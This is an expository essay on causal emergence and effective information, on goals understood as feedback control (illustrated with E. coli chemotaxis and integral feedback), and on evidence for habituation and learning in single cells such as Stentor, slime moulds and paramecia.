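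Their measure is effective information. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its possible states equally often and record its next state. The score, in bits, is how much knowing the chosen state reduces our uncertainty about the next one, on average. Erik Hoel's *A primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, uses a light switch as an example. If the bulb always follows the switch, the score is 1 bit. If the bulb stays off 20 per cent of the time when the switch is up, the score drops to 0.61 bits.

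*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives a general recipe for causal emergence. One version has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves to any of those three with a probability of 1/3 each. If it is in D, it always stays there.

Set the system to each of the four states a quarter of the time. Each state then also comes up a quarter of the time at the next step. Hoel's formula asks how far each starting state shifts the probabilities away from this average:

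- Starting in A narrows four equally likely outcomes to three, which gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The same is true of B and C.
- Starting in D narrows four outcomes to one, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
- The average is (0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2) / 4, or about 0.81 bits.

We can now group A, B and C into a single state, X. From X the system always goes to X, and from D it always goes to D. If we set it to each of these two states half the time, either starting state narrows two equally likely outcomes to one, which gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The coarse description scores about 0.19 bits higher than the fine one.

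The gap grows with the number of states that move at random. With seven of them and one that stays put, the fine-grained score is about 0.54 bits. Adding more random states brings it closer to zero, while the grouped score stays at 1 bit.

Grouping can raise the score even without randomness. Another of the 2013 models has six deterministic logic gates, each switching on only if both its inputs were on. Many different states lead to the same next state, so the present state often makes little difference to what follows. Hoel gives scores of 2.43 bits for the individual gates and 3 bits for the best grouping.

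Some readers drew strong conclusions from results like these. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), the information theorist Simon DeDeo said that desires and beliefs "are not just shorthand for the real causes", and that a finer description would miss those causes. If effective information could establish that, it would provide a quantitative reply to Kim.

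### The choice of interventions

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, thinks the gain comes from a change in the weights. In the four-state example, the fine-grained calculation puts the system in A, B or C three-quarters of the time, but the coarse calculation puts it in X, which groups those same three states, only half the time. Aaronson says a fair comparison would derive the coarse weights from the fine ones.

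With matching weights, the difference disappears:

| Weights used | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights at each scale (Hoel) | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Equal weights for A, B, C and D at both scales (Aaronson) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Equal weights for X and D at both scales | 1 bit | 1 bit |

We should expect this, because anyone who knows the system is in B also knows it is in X, so the finer description can't make them worse at predicting what comes next.

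Hoel reasonably replies that Aaronson's proposal would make the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb depend on how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". Someone testing a switch instead tries both positions equally often, and learns something true about the switch by doing so.

So equal weights may well be the right choice for an experiment on X and D, but that doesn't show that the coarse description contains causal information missing from the fine one. One score covers four settings and the other covers two, so they measure different things. One can accept all of Hoel's arithmetic and conclude only that the coarse model is a better guide for deciding what to do. Hoel concedes that nobody has proved that effective information is the uniquely correct measure of causation, and he says that nothing in the theory conflicts with physicalism.

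Hoel has since revised the theory, first in a preprint, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), and then in *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026). The new version starts from sufficiency and necessity, which recur in many theories of causation. Sufficiency is how reliably a cause brings about its effect, and necessity is how unlikely the effect would be without it. *Consilience in Causation* reports finding causal emergence with more than a dozen measures of causation, of which effective information was the most conservative. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one formula.

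The revision also drops the idea of a single winning scale. Higher levels now add to the lowest level's causal contribution instead of replacing it, which is a milder answer to Kim. Hoel also says the gain no longer depends on giving each scale its own equal weights.

The four-state example supports this and shows where the gain comes from. One version of the new score is effective information divided by its maximum for that number of states. With Aaronson's matching weights, the effective information is 0.81 bits at both scales. The maximum is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two, so the score rises from 0.41 to 0.81. The grouped description provides no more information, but it leaves out the unpredictable movements among A, B and C. Leaving them out is often a good idea, though it is a modest kind of emergence.

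Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes if every fine-grained state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. A complete classical description of an isolated universe would meet both conditions, because its laws determine past states as well as future ones. Hoel answers that nobody could intervene on such a universe from outside, so it would contain no causes at any level. He may be right, but then causal emergence applies only to descriptions of parts of the world, and Kim's question about what happens in the whole remains open.

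### Useful variables that are not goals

Aaronson doesn't object to higher-level causes as such. He says that he scratched his nose because it itched, and that his nose is made of particles whose behaviour physics determines, at least probabilistically. He sees no contradiction between these statements and thinks most reductionists would agree. A higher-level explanation can show which changes would have made a difference and which wouldn't, without adding a force to physics.

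This helps the case for voltage, money and itches, but it gives less support to the claim that neutrophils have goals. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* gives thermodynamics as a typical example of causal emergence, because pressure and temperature follow neat laws while the molecules collide at random. Hardly anyone concludes that a gas is trying to reach a certain pressure. Levin's voltage is also a physical quantity, and showing that it controls anatomy does not by itself show that the tissue has a goal.

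The same caution applies to measurements on organisms. The review *Emergence* (2025) describes how Klein and colleagues applied Hoel's measures to networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species. Multicellular organisms generally showed more causal emergence than single-celled ones. But we can't tell from a map of which proteins interact how an organism would respond to an obstacle.

Fulda proposes that a goal explains why an animal took one course and not another, while the mechanism explains how its body produced the movement. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle does, and would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right, because that is what catching the gazelle requires. Fulda holds that goals explain without being extra causes, so they wouldn't replace muscles as the cause of the movement. Kim would probably not have accepted this, because he thought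 that complete explanations exclude one another much as causes do. But two explanations can surely both be correct if they answer different questions, as with Mayr's four reasons for the warbler's departure.

A goal-based explanation still has to be true of the system, and it is easy to find one that fits only while conditions stay the same. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, discusses a gas in two connected chambers. An imaginary gatekeeper called Maxwell's demon lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, so all the gas ends up on the left. Someone who ignores the demon can describe the gas quite accurately as wanting to shrink, but that description fails whenever the demon stops sorting molecules.

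Samengo concludes that goals depend partly on where an observer draws the boundary of a system. Perhaps they do, but removing the demon for a while is a perturbation test, and its result doesn't depend on the observer's preferences. The gas fails the test because it does nothing different to get to the left when the demon is away.

Hoel uses a thermostat to explain why large-scale causes matter. The room's temperature explains why the thermostat reads 20°C better than the position of every air molecule does, because countless other arrangements of the molecules would have given the same reading. But an unheated shed also has a temperature, and nobody thinks that temperature is the shed's goal. If the heated room is part of a system with a goal, the goal is the temperature set on the dial. We can test this by opening a window and seeing whether the heating comes on.

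## Goals as feedback control

When someone sets a thermostat to 20°C in a cold room, the boiler comes on because the room's current temperature is below the set one. The room's future temperature doesn't cause this. An old objection to explaining anything by its goal is that a future state can't cause a present event. In the 1940s, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, offered this kind of feedback as an answer.

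### Steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, is the classic account of goals as feedback control. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for estimating where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

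"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose of its own. Suppose the torpedo steers by sound, with a microphone on each side. If the target ship is to the left, the left microphone picks up more noise. A circuit subtracts one reading from the other, and the difference moves the rudder until the readings match. So the torpedo has a sensor (the microphones), a set point (no difference between them), a comparison (the subtraction) and a correction (the rudder). Only present events move the rudder, even though the collision is in the future. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error.

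Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to call behaviour teleological when negative feedback controls it. They thought teleology had lost credibility mainly because people took it to require causes that come after their effects. Without that requirement, a system can be both teleological and deterministic.

Many machines don't qualify as purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't work towards a final condition. Loeb's plant lice probably do qualify, since on his account they balanced the light on their two eyes much as the torpedo balances the sound at its microphones. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have called this mechanism purposeful, though Loeb meant it to replace the will as an explanation. They classed the tropisms of single-celled organisms as simple feedback behaviour that involves no prediction. An amoeba only follows a source,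 they said, while a cat chasing a mouse predicts where the mouse will be and runs there.

The theory also describes one way goal-seeking goes wrong. If a correction is too strong, the system overshoots, corrects the other way, and overshoots by more. The essay compares this with what happens in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this feedback, an idea that doesn't follow from knowing only that the patient wants a drink.

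"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a weaker definition of purpose than its account of feedback. It defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The paper acknowledges that this definition is vague, and whether behaviour counts as purposeful depends a good deal on who interprets it.

### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and later lectures, tried to improve on earlier accounts by looking for objective features of goal-directed behaviour. Two became standard, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that a system can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. Persistence means that it keeps heading for that end when disturbed, because changes in the system compensate for the disturbance.

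Sommerhoff stressed that the compensation must work across a range of circumstances, including ones that never arise, so a single success is poor evidence of a goal. Samengo gives the example of a car that gets from one place to another once. It may or may not be self-driving, and the way to find out is to vary where it starts and what traffic it meets.

A perturbation test does this deliberately. The disturbance should be new to the system, because a machine with a list of prepared detours would get round every obstacle on the list without any feedback. It should also be one the system can correct. If someone removes a wall of the house and the room stays cold, we learn about the size of the boiler but very little about the thermostat.

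### How a bacterium finds its way

Bacterial chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, is probably the best case in biology for testing these ideas, because researchers know nearly all the parts. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by turning its flagella, long filaments driven by rotary motors. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, the motors usually turn anticlockwise and the cell swims fairly straight for about a second. Occasionally some motors switch to clockwise, the flagella fly apart, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a new random direction.

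A bacterium compares attractant concentrations over time because it is too small to compare them at its two ends. It tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so runs towards the source last longer than runs away from it. The cell therefore drifts towards the source, even though it picks each new direction at random.

The signal passes through a short chain of proteins:

1. Receptors in the membrane bind the attractant. Each is attached to an enzyme called CheA.
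2. CheA attaches phosphate groups to itself and hands them on to a second protein, CheY. When the receptors bind attractant, CheA does this more slowly.
3. CheY that carries a phosphate makes the motors switch direction, so less of it means fewer tumbles.

With only these parts, CheA's activity would stay low in water rich in attractant, the cell would hardly ever tumble, and a further rise would make no difference. A slower process called methylation prevents this. The enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. After a rise in attractant, CheA becomes less active and CheB removes fewer tags, while CheR keeps adding them. Tags build up over a few minutes until CheA is as active as it was before.

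Biologists call this return "adaptation". In *E. coli*, the resting rate of tumbling stays about the same while the background concentration varies over five orders of magnitude.

### Why the return is exact

It is harder to explain why methylation stops at the right level of activity than why it pushes activity in the right direction. In early models, activity returned exactly to its earlier level because the reaction rates were chosen very precisely, and a small change in the amount of one enzyme would have prevented this.

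Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, found a design that doesn't need such luck. It rests on two assumptions. CheR works flat out, so it adds tags at a constant rate. CheB removes tags only from active receptors, so it works faster when activity is higher. In the simplest version, with A for activity and M for the amount of methylated receptor:

dM/dt = R − B × A/(K + A)

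Here R and B are the top speeds of the two enzymes, and K is a constant that describes how readily CheB binds. Methylation stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at only one level of activity:

A = K × R/(B − R)

This formula includes the enzymes but not the concentration of attractant, so activity returns to the same level whatever the concentration. If R is 1 and B is 3, activity settles at half of K. If the cell makes twice as much CheR, so that R is 2, activity settles at twice K, four times as high, but it still returns exactly to this level after every change in attractant.

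To see how far this holds in a fuller model, Barkai and Leibler randomly altered its parameters in thousands of simulations. When they doubled or halved every parameter at once, more than 80 per cent of the altered models still came within 15 per cent of a perfect return. The return time varied much more.

Uri Alon and colleagues, Barkai and Leibler among them, tested this in living bacteria in 1999. They engineered *E. coli* so that they could set the amount of CheR, added a large dose of attractant, and counted tumbles from video recordings. Biocircuits gives approximate values taken from their graphs, including these:

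| CheR, compared with normal | Time to adapt | Resting tumbles per second | Precision (1 = exact return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 times | 22 minutes | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 times | 9 minutes | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 5.7 times | 1 minute | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The time to adapt fell about twentyfold and the resting rate more than tripled, while precision varied around 1 with no clear trend. Without CheR, the cells neither tumbled nor adapted. This is a good perturbation test because no experimenter had ever set the supply of CheR in *E. coli* before, and Barkai and Leibler had predicted which properties should change and which shouldn't.

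However, the return is less exact than the word suggests. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, measured the pathway's activity directly and found that precision declined as they added more attractant, probably because each receptor has only four or five places for tags, and they fill up. Adaptation to aspartate, the attractant in Alon's experiment, was among the more precise cases. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* reports an average precision of 0.79 in single cells, with large differences between cells. I would not count this against the feedback account, because a boiler at full power also fails to keep a house warm in a hard enough frost.

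### Integral feedback

Engineers had long used integral control, which behaves like this. An integral controller adds up its past errors and uses the running total as its correction. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral control, and argued that any robust system with a perfect return must contain it in some form.

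Two equations are enough for a simple version:

y = u − x

dx/dt = k(y − y₀)

The output y is what the system keeps steady, y₀ is its set point, u is the input from outside, and x is the correction. The second equation makes the correction grow while y is above y₀ and shrink while y is below it. In *E. coli*, y corresponds to activity and x to methylation, but the signs are reversed because attractants lower activity.

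Let y₀ be 1 and k be 0.1 per second. With u at 3, the system rests with x at 2 and y at 1. Now u jumps to 5 and stays there. The correction hasn't had time to change, so y jumps to 3. The error is 2, and x starts to rise at 0.2 per second. As x rises, y falls and the error shrinks, so x rises more slowly:

y = 1 + 2e^(−0.1t)

After 10 seconds, the time constant, the error has dropped to about 37 per cent of its original size and y is 1.74. After 30 seconds, y is 1.10. Eventually x reaches 4 and y returns to 1. The system can't settle anywhere else, because x keeps changing until the error is zero. Doubling k would halve the time constant without changing where the system settles, much as extra CheR made the bacteria adapt faster with about the same precision.

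If u instead keeps rising, say by 0.2 every second, x must rise at the same rate to keep up. This takes a constant error of 2, so y stays at 3 for as long as u rises. A swimming bacterium needs this response so that, while the attractant keeps increasing, its activity stays away from the resting level and it goes on tumbling less. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* suggests that we can see perfect adaptation as a by-product of sensing change over time.

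### A marble in syrup

Put a marble in a bowl of syrup and knock it 2 centimetres off centre. The syrup is thick enough that the marble's speed depends only on the force on it, so it creeps back according to

dz/dt = −0.1z

where z is its distance from the centre. This is the same equation that the controller's error obeyed, and a graph of one return would look exactly like a graph of the other. Yet hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to reach the middle of the bowl.

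The marble and the integral controller respond differently to a lasting disturbance. If a steady push would move the marble at 0.2 centimetres per second from the centre, the marble comes to rest 2 centimetres away, where the slope pushes back equally hard. The integral controller returned to exactly 1 even though u stayed at 5.

If a system had to return exactly to its set point to have a goal, some ordinary thermostats would not qualify. One kind runs its heater in proportion to how far the room is below the set point. If the set point is 20°C, the heater is off at that temperature, so the room can't stay there on a cold day. If it is 10°C outside and each degree of shortfall provides enough heat to keep the room 4 degrees warmer than outdoors, the room settles at 18°C. If it is 0°C outside, the room settles at 16°C. People who already thought a thermostat had a goal would presumably still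 think so after learning this.

Exact return to a set point isn't sufficient for having a goal either. When a battery is connected in a single loop with a resistor and a capacitor, a component that stores charge, the voltage across the resistor jumps and then falls back to zero, however strong the battery is. The circuit obeys the controller's two equations with a set point of zero, where u is the battery's voltage, x the capacitor's and y the resistor's. But it would be odd to say that the circuit's goal is to have no voltage across its resistor.

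Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble and the circuit at an earlier stage, because they limited purpose to active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. But they classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a vulture soaring towards a carcass surely has a goal if any animal does.

Nagel also tried requiring that the variables that bring about the return be independent, meaning that each could have had a different value while the others stayed the same. The marble fails this condition because its distance from the centre fixes the force that returns it. A room's temperature doesn't fix what a heater does until somebody wires the two together, and cutting the wire leaves both room and heater intact. This suggests that finding and disabling the part that carries the error would be a useful experiment. The capacitor is a more awkward case for Nagel because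 one can charge it to any voltage beforehand, so whether the circuit passes depends on which variables one considers.

Feedback control alone seems too broad a test for goals, which is one reason some philosophers also require that the system have a history of natural selection or maintain itself.

### Goals that do not exist

The 1943 essay said that to attain a goal, "some signals from the goal are necessary". The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that people often look for things that aren't there. Someone can feel around in the dark for matches when there are none in the room, and absent matches send no signals. The same difficulty arises with the breast cells that kept crawling towards a growth factor after researchers had washed it away. Rosenblueth and Wiener defended their approach in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), and Taylor wrote a rejoinder.

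The sentence about signals was a mistake, but the theory doesn't depend on it. A controller needs a set point and information about the present state to compare with it, and neither has to come from the goal. A thermostat connected to a broken boiler still has a set point of 20°C, even if the room never reaches that temperature.

This reply works only if the set point is somewhere in the system. Levin accepts this, and says that if a tissue works like a thermostat, it must represent its set point in some form that a researcher could find. Barkai and Leibler write that the activity of the *E. coli* network is "continuously compared" to a reference value, but no molecule stores that value. It is the level of activity at which CheR and CheB work equally fast. This could also be described as two reactions in balance, with no comparison taking place. But changing the amount of CheR changes the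 level that activity returns to, as turning a thermostat's dial would, and that seems to be all a set point has to do.

The person looking for matches is harder to explain. Something in that person's brain must be about matches, and feedback theory doesn't explain how a physical state comes to be about one thing and not another. The bacterium's set point is only a level of activity, so it can function whether or not the bacterium knows anything about food.

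### Too many goals

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), Israel Scheffler raised the problem of missing goals again and added that one piece of behaviour usually fits several goals. A heating system that keeps a room at 20°C also keeps the butter soft and brings the gas company income. If all three results always occur together, we can't use persistence and plasticity to determine which of them is the goal.

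Candidate goals can be tested by separating outcomes that usually occur together. Heating a room also softens the butter in it, but if someone moves the butter to the fridge, the heating does nothing to soften it. *E. coli* has at least three candidate goals: keeping its activity at the usual level, reaching more attractant, and finding food.

In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) distinguish the feedback inside a bacterium's sensor from an outer loop, in which swimming changes what the cell senses next. Only the inner loop has a set point in the ordinary sense. In the equations, the goal is to hold that set point, but this is not what people mean when they say that a bacterium seeks nutrients. A cell with no other goal could do no better than stay in water with a uniform attractant concentration. The outer loop drives the cell towards more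 attractant but has no target concentration.

Some evidence suggests that the inner loop serves the outer one. In simulations by Neumann and colleagues, reducing the precision of adaptation to about 60 per cent hardly slowed the cells' progress up a gradient, although they gathered less tightly at the peak. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* describes bacteria without CheR that evolved to regain some chemotaxis without recovering adaptation on the timescale that matters for swimming. They reached the same result by a different route, but this took generations of selection, so it isn't plasticity in any one bacterium.

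How strongly a chemical attracts *E. coli* also doesn't always match its value as food. The bacterium responds strongly to a chemical imitation of aspartate that it cannot metabolise. Serine, a nutrient, also attracts it but slows its growth at high concentrations. Adaptation to serine fails at around those concentrations, and Neumann and colleagues speculate that this keeps the bacteria from gathering where serine would harm them. On the whole, "moving towards what its receptors detect" describes the behaviour better than "looking for food".

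But this way of testing always favours the narrowest description. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat, the heating goes off while the room stays cold, so perhaps the thermostat's goal was only ever to control the temperature of its own sensor. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that a person who drinks clear vinegar by mistake had only the goal of drinking something that looked like water. After one sip, they put the glass down and go to find some water, which shows that water was their goal. A thermostat with one sensor can't detect that the candle has made its reading wrong for the room. *E. coli* has several kinds of receptor, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it uses one to check another.

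## Memory as a lasting physical change

The methyl tags on the receptors of *E. coli* change more slowly than the attractant around a swimming cell, so they reflect the recent past. Biologists often call these tags a memory. A dent in a table also reflects the past, but people don't consider it a memory.

### What a dent lacks

"Memory" can mean at least four things, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

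- A lasting trace. Something happened to the system and left a physical difference in it. A dent is enough.
- A trace that alters later behaviour. A sheet of paper folds more easily along an old crease.
- A trace that the system uses. Some parts of the system make the trace, other parts respond to it, and the result helps the system to regulate itself.
- Stored content. The trace is about something and can be right or wrong. People who remember parking on the third floor are mistaken if the car is on the fourth.

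The difficult word in this list is "uses". A river cuts a channel, and the channel guides the water that comes later, but the river doesn't do anything better as a result. *E. coli* is different, because a cell that can't add methyl tags can't adapt to a change in attractant. So one way to test whether a system uses a trace is to disable whatever makes the trace and see whether the system gets worse at something.

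It is harder to say whether the tags have content. We could say that they stand for the recent concentration of attractant, and that they would be wrong if someone altered them with a drug. But we don't need this to explain how the bacterium swims, because it is enough to say that the tags affect CheA and CheA affects the motors. Someone who thinks that memory always involves a representation will therefore say that the bacterium has no memory, while others can call this memory without representation, though both accept the same account of how the bacterium works.

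Content would explain more if a system's behaviour suited a past situation but not the present one. The breast cells that kept crawling towards where a growth factor had been, after researchers washed it away, seem to be an example. However, a drifting boat can also keep heading towards where a buoy was after somebody removes it, without remembering the buoy.

Psychologists have a similar disagreement about learning. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021), Samuel Gershman and colleagues start from a broad definition of learning as any persistent and adaptive change in an organism's behaviour that results from its experience. They point out that this includes growing up and changes of mood, so researchers usually add a hypothesis about the mechanism. In one tradition, learning forms or strengthens connections. In another, it extracts information from experience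 and stores it for later use. A trace that the system uses is enough for the first tradition, but the second requires stored content.

### Telling habituation from tiredness

Most of the experiments concern habituation, a learned decline in response to a repeated harmless stimulus. The most popular single-celled subject is *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism about a millimetre long. It anchors itself at one end and filters food from the water at the other. When something bumps it, it contracts into a ball and can't feed until it has stretched out again. Contracting is useful if a predator caused the bump, but if it was only a strand of algae, the cell misses a chance to feed for no benefit.

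Suppose *Stentor* stops contracting after twenty taps. Perhaps it has learned to ignore them, or perhaps it is damaged or worn out. Researchers use several checks:

- If the response comes back after a rest, the cell wasn't permanently damaged. This doesn't rule out tiredness, because tired muscles recover as well.
- If a different or stronger stimulus still produces a full response, the machinery for responding still works. *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2023) reports that habituated cells still contract to a strong tap.
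- If the cell has recovered and then habituates faster the second time, something must have outlasted the recovery.

In 1969 the biologist David Wood added another check. He found that habituation in *Stentor* depended on how many taps a cell had received, not on how many times it had contracted. If contracting had tired the cells out, the number of contractions should have mattered.

Psychologists have drawn up ten hallmarks of habituation from work on animals. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, treat only two as necessary: the response declines with repeated stimulation and recovers after a pause. By that standard, an electronic circuit made of resistors, a capacitor and diodes habituates, because its output shrinks with each voltage pulse and returns after a pause. This is a good reason not to rely much on the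 word "habituation". The circuit has a trace that alters its later behaviour, but it doesn't benefit from that trace.

Smart and colleagues also separate habituation from the kind of adaptation found in bacterial chemotaxis, and a system can show either one without the other. Adaptation concerns the level at which a response settles when the input stays constant, while habituation concerns how successive responses shrink when the input comes in pulses.

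### A circuit that habituates

Jeremy Gunawardena's group at Harvard asked what chemistry a single cell would need to habituate. In *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning* (2024), Eckert and colleagues built mathematical models from two arrangements common in cells. In negative feedback, the response produces something that inhibits later responses. In an incoherent feedforward loop, the stimulus itself both triggers the response and produces the inhibitor.

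A toy version shows how both work. Let x be the amount of inhibitor present when a tap arrives, and let the strength of the response be

response = 1/(1 + x)

Taps come once a minute, and half of the inhibitor breaks down between taps. In the feedforward version, each tap adds 1 unit of inhibitor. In the feedback version, each response adds an amount equal to its strength.

| Tap | Response, feedforward | Response, feedback |
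|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| After many taps | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Both versions recover. In the feedforward version, the last tap of a long series leaves 2 units of inhibitor. Five minutes later only 0.06 units remain, and the next response is 0.94.

The division in the formula matters because it makes the system nonlinear. Smart and colleagues prove that no linear system whose output can't go below zero will habituate. In a linear system, the response to a series of taps is the sum of the responses to each tap, so if those responses are never negative, whatever remains of the earlier ones can only add to the next.

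Wood's result helps decide between the two versions for *Stentor*. If contracting produced the inhibitor, cells that contracted more readily should habituate sooner. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026), from Gershman's group, found almost no relation between how readily a cell contracted at first and how many taps it took to habituate. That counts against feedback from the contraction itself, though an earlier step, such as the current through the cell's touch receptors, could still supply it.

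Animals tend to recover sooner after rapid stimulation, but the toy circuit does the opposite. When taps come every half minute, its inhibitor builds up to a higher level, and it takes about 46 seconds longer to recover. Eckert and colleagues reproduced the faster recovery, along with the other hallmarks that involve a single kind of stimulus, by linking two such circuits in series and making one slower than the other. PRBB's *Single cells are capable of learning* describes the result as two kinds of memory storage, one for reacting immediately and one for the longer term.

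This work is entirely mathematical, and the group tested no cells. The models make it more plausible that a cell could habituate much as an animal does, but experiments are needed to find out whether any cell works this way.

### Does *Stentor* have a second store?

*A quantitative portrait* provides the best data so far. A small electromagnetic piston tapped a dish from below 60 times, waited, and tapped it another 60 times. The researchers varied the interval between taps from one to three minutes and the wait from one to five hours. They scored 100 cells under each of the twelve combinations, for a total of 144,000 responses.

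A typical cell tapped once a minute lost half its initial tendency to contract after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, the tendency had recovered to about 70 per cent of its original level, and halving it again took 36 per cent fewer taps.

Incomplete recovery would have given the cells a head start, but it can't fully explain why they relearned faster. One of the paper's reviewers had long suspected that it explained faster relearning in *Stentor*, including in the reviewer's own results. To test this, *A quantitative portrait* plotted how fast the response was falling against how high it was at that moment. If the cells had merely restarted partway down the same curve, the plots for the two series would have overlapped. They didn't, and the reviewer called the result "very strong". At the same level of responsiveness, cells that had been through the taps before learned faster, so the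 earlier taps must have changed something besides responsiveness.

The recovery data also seem to fit two stores. After an hour's rest, cells had regained about 70 per cent of their responsiveness if tapped every minute, 47 per cent if tapped every two minutes, and 33 per cent if tapped every three. The toy circuit couldn't produce this pattern. But 60 taps at three-minute intervals take three hours, so the cells that recovered most slowly had also trained for the longest time. An experiment with equal training times would help distinguish between the two explanations.

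A sceptic can accept all this and say that *Stentor*'s touch receptors merely lose sensitivity, at two different speeds. In an animal, we can ask whether the change is in the sense organ or further in, and call it habituation only in the second case. It isn't clear that this distinction makes sense for a single cell. It is more useful to ask whether the change benefits the cell. The usual explanation is that habituated cells eat more, and an experiment could test this by comparing their food intake during a long series of harmless taps with that of cells that can't habituate.

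### Slime moulds and bitter bridges

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that creeps over rotting wood. It is a single enormous cell with many nuclei. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour put slime moulds at one end of a jelly bridge with food at the other. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine at bitter but harmless doses. At first the slime moulds crossed the bitter bridges slowly, with only a thin strand. After about six days they crossed as quickly as slime moulds on plain bridges. After two days without the bitter substance, they again crossed the bitter bridges slowly.

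Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still hesitated over caffeine, and those used to caffeine still hesitated over quinine. Boisseau and colleagues took this as evidence against fatigue and sensory adaptation. It is good evidence against fatigue, since a tired slime mould should be slow on every bridge, but weaker evidence against sensory adaptation, because exposure to quinine could make a cell less sensitive only to quinine.

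Later work with salt in Dussutour's laboratory gave this worry experimental support. In 2019 Boussard and colleagues trained slime moulds to cross salty bridges for six days, then let them dry out into a dormant state. When the slime moulds revived a month later, they still crossed readily. But they had taken up salt during training and kept it while dormant. The researchers then had untrained slime moulds absorb salt for two hours, and these behaved as though they had been trained. The researchers called the absorbed salt a "circulating memory".

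The salt a slime mould absorbs is a lasting trace that alters its later behaviour. The trace may also be useful, because absorbing salt without harm is some evidence that the slime mould can tolerate more. But this may not be enough to make it a memory. Soup that tastes bland after a plate of anchovies doesn't show that the diner is remembering anything. The salt experiment gives little support to the idea that the slime mould stores content, since the trace is simply salt, and its effect on the cell doesn't seem to depend on its standing for anything.

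Quinine may not work in the same way. Boisseau's slime moulds lost their habituation to it within two days, while the dormant ones kept their salt for a month. Researchers could measure the quinine inside a habituated slime mould and then try to remove it before the two days had passed. If the hesitation returned as soon as the quinine was gone, there would be no need to suppose that anything else stored the memory.

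### Learning that one thing predicts another

Associative learning would be more impressive. In Pavlov's experiments, a dog came to salivate at a signal that predicted food. The main difficulty in testing for this kind of learning is distinguishing it from sensitisation, a general increase in responsiveness after something strong or unpleasant. People who have just heard an explosion may jump when a door closes, although they haven't learned that doors predict explosions. The standard check is an unpaired control group, which receives the same stimuli equally often but never together.

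Some early evidence of learning was undermined by a later test. Paramecia, single-celled pond organisms that swim with tiny hairs, got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming down it. They seemed to have learned that swimming down brought relief. In 1994 Hinkle and Wood ran a similar test on *Stentor* with the exit at the top. The cells still swam down more often as the trials went on, even though this took them away from the exit.

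Beatrice Gelber, who began training paramecia as a graduate student at Indiana University, produced the most disputed results. In her first experiment, published in 1952, she repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture for 15 seconds. On every third trial she coated the wire with bacteria, which paramecia eat. After this training, more of them clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained group. In a second experiment she used only clean wires, and the paramecia showed no increase. She later reported that the effect vanished in the dark. The effect lasted at least three hours if she spread out the training trials, but not if she ran them close together. In later work it lasted up to twelve hours.

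Donald Jensen, another psychologist, thought the wire had left bacteria in the water and the paramecia were gathering around them. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the culture between trials. Jensen said she hadn't stirred it enough. In 1958 Katz and Deterline repeated her experiment and got the effect, but when they stirred vigorously after the last training trial, the effect disappeared.

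For decades most reviewers thought this settled the question, but Gershman and colleagues think they were wrong. Psychologists now know that animals stop responding to a signal if food turns up just as often without it. Stirring spread the bacteria through the dish, so the wire no longer predicted where food was. On this reading, the paramecia behaved as Pavlov's dogs would have in the same situation. The psychologist James McConnell objected more simply that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze right after being shaken.

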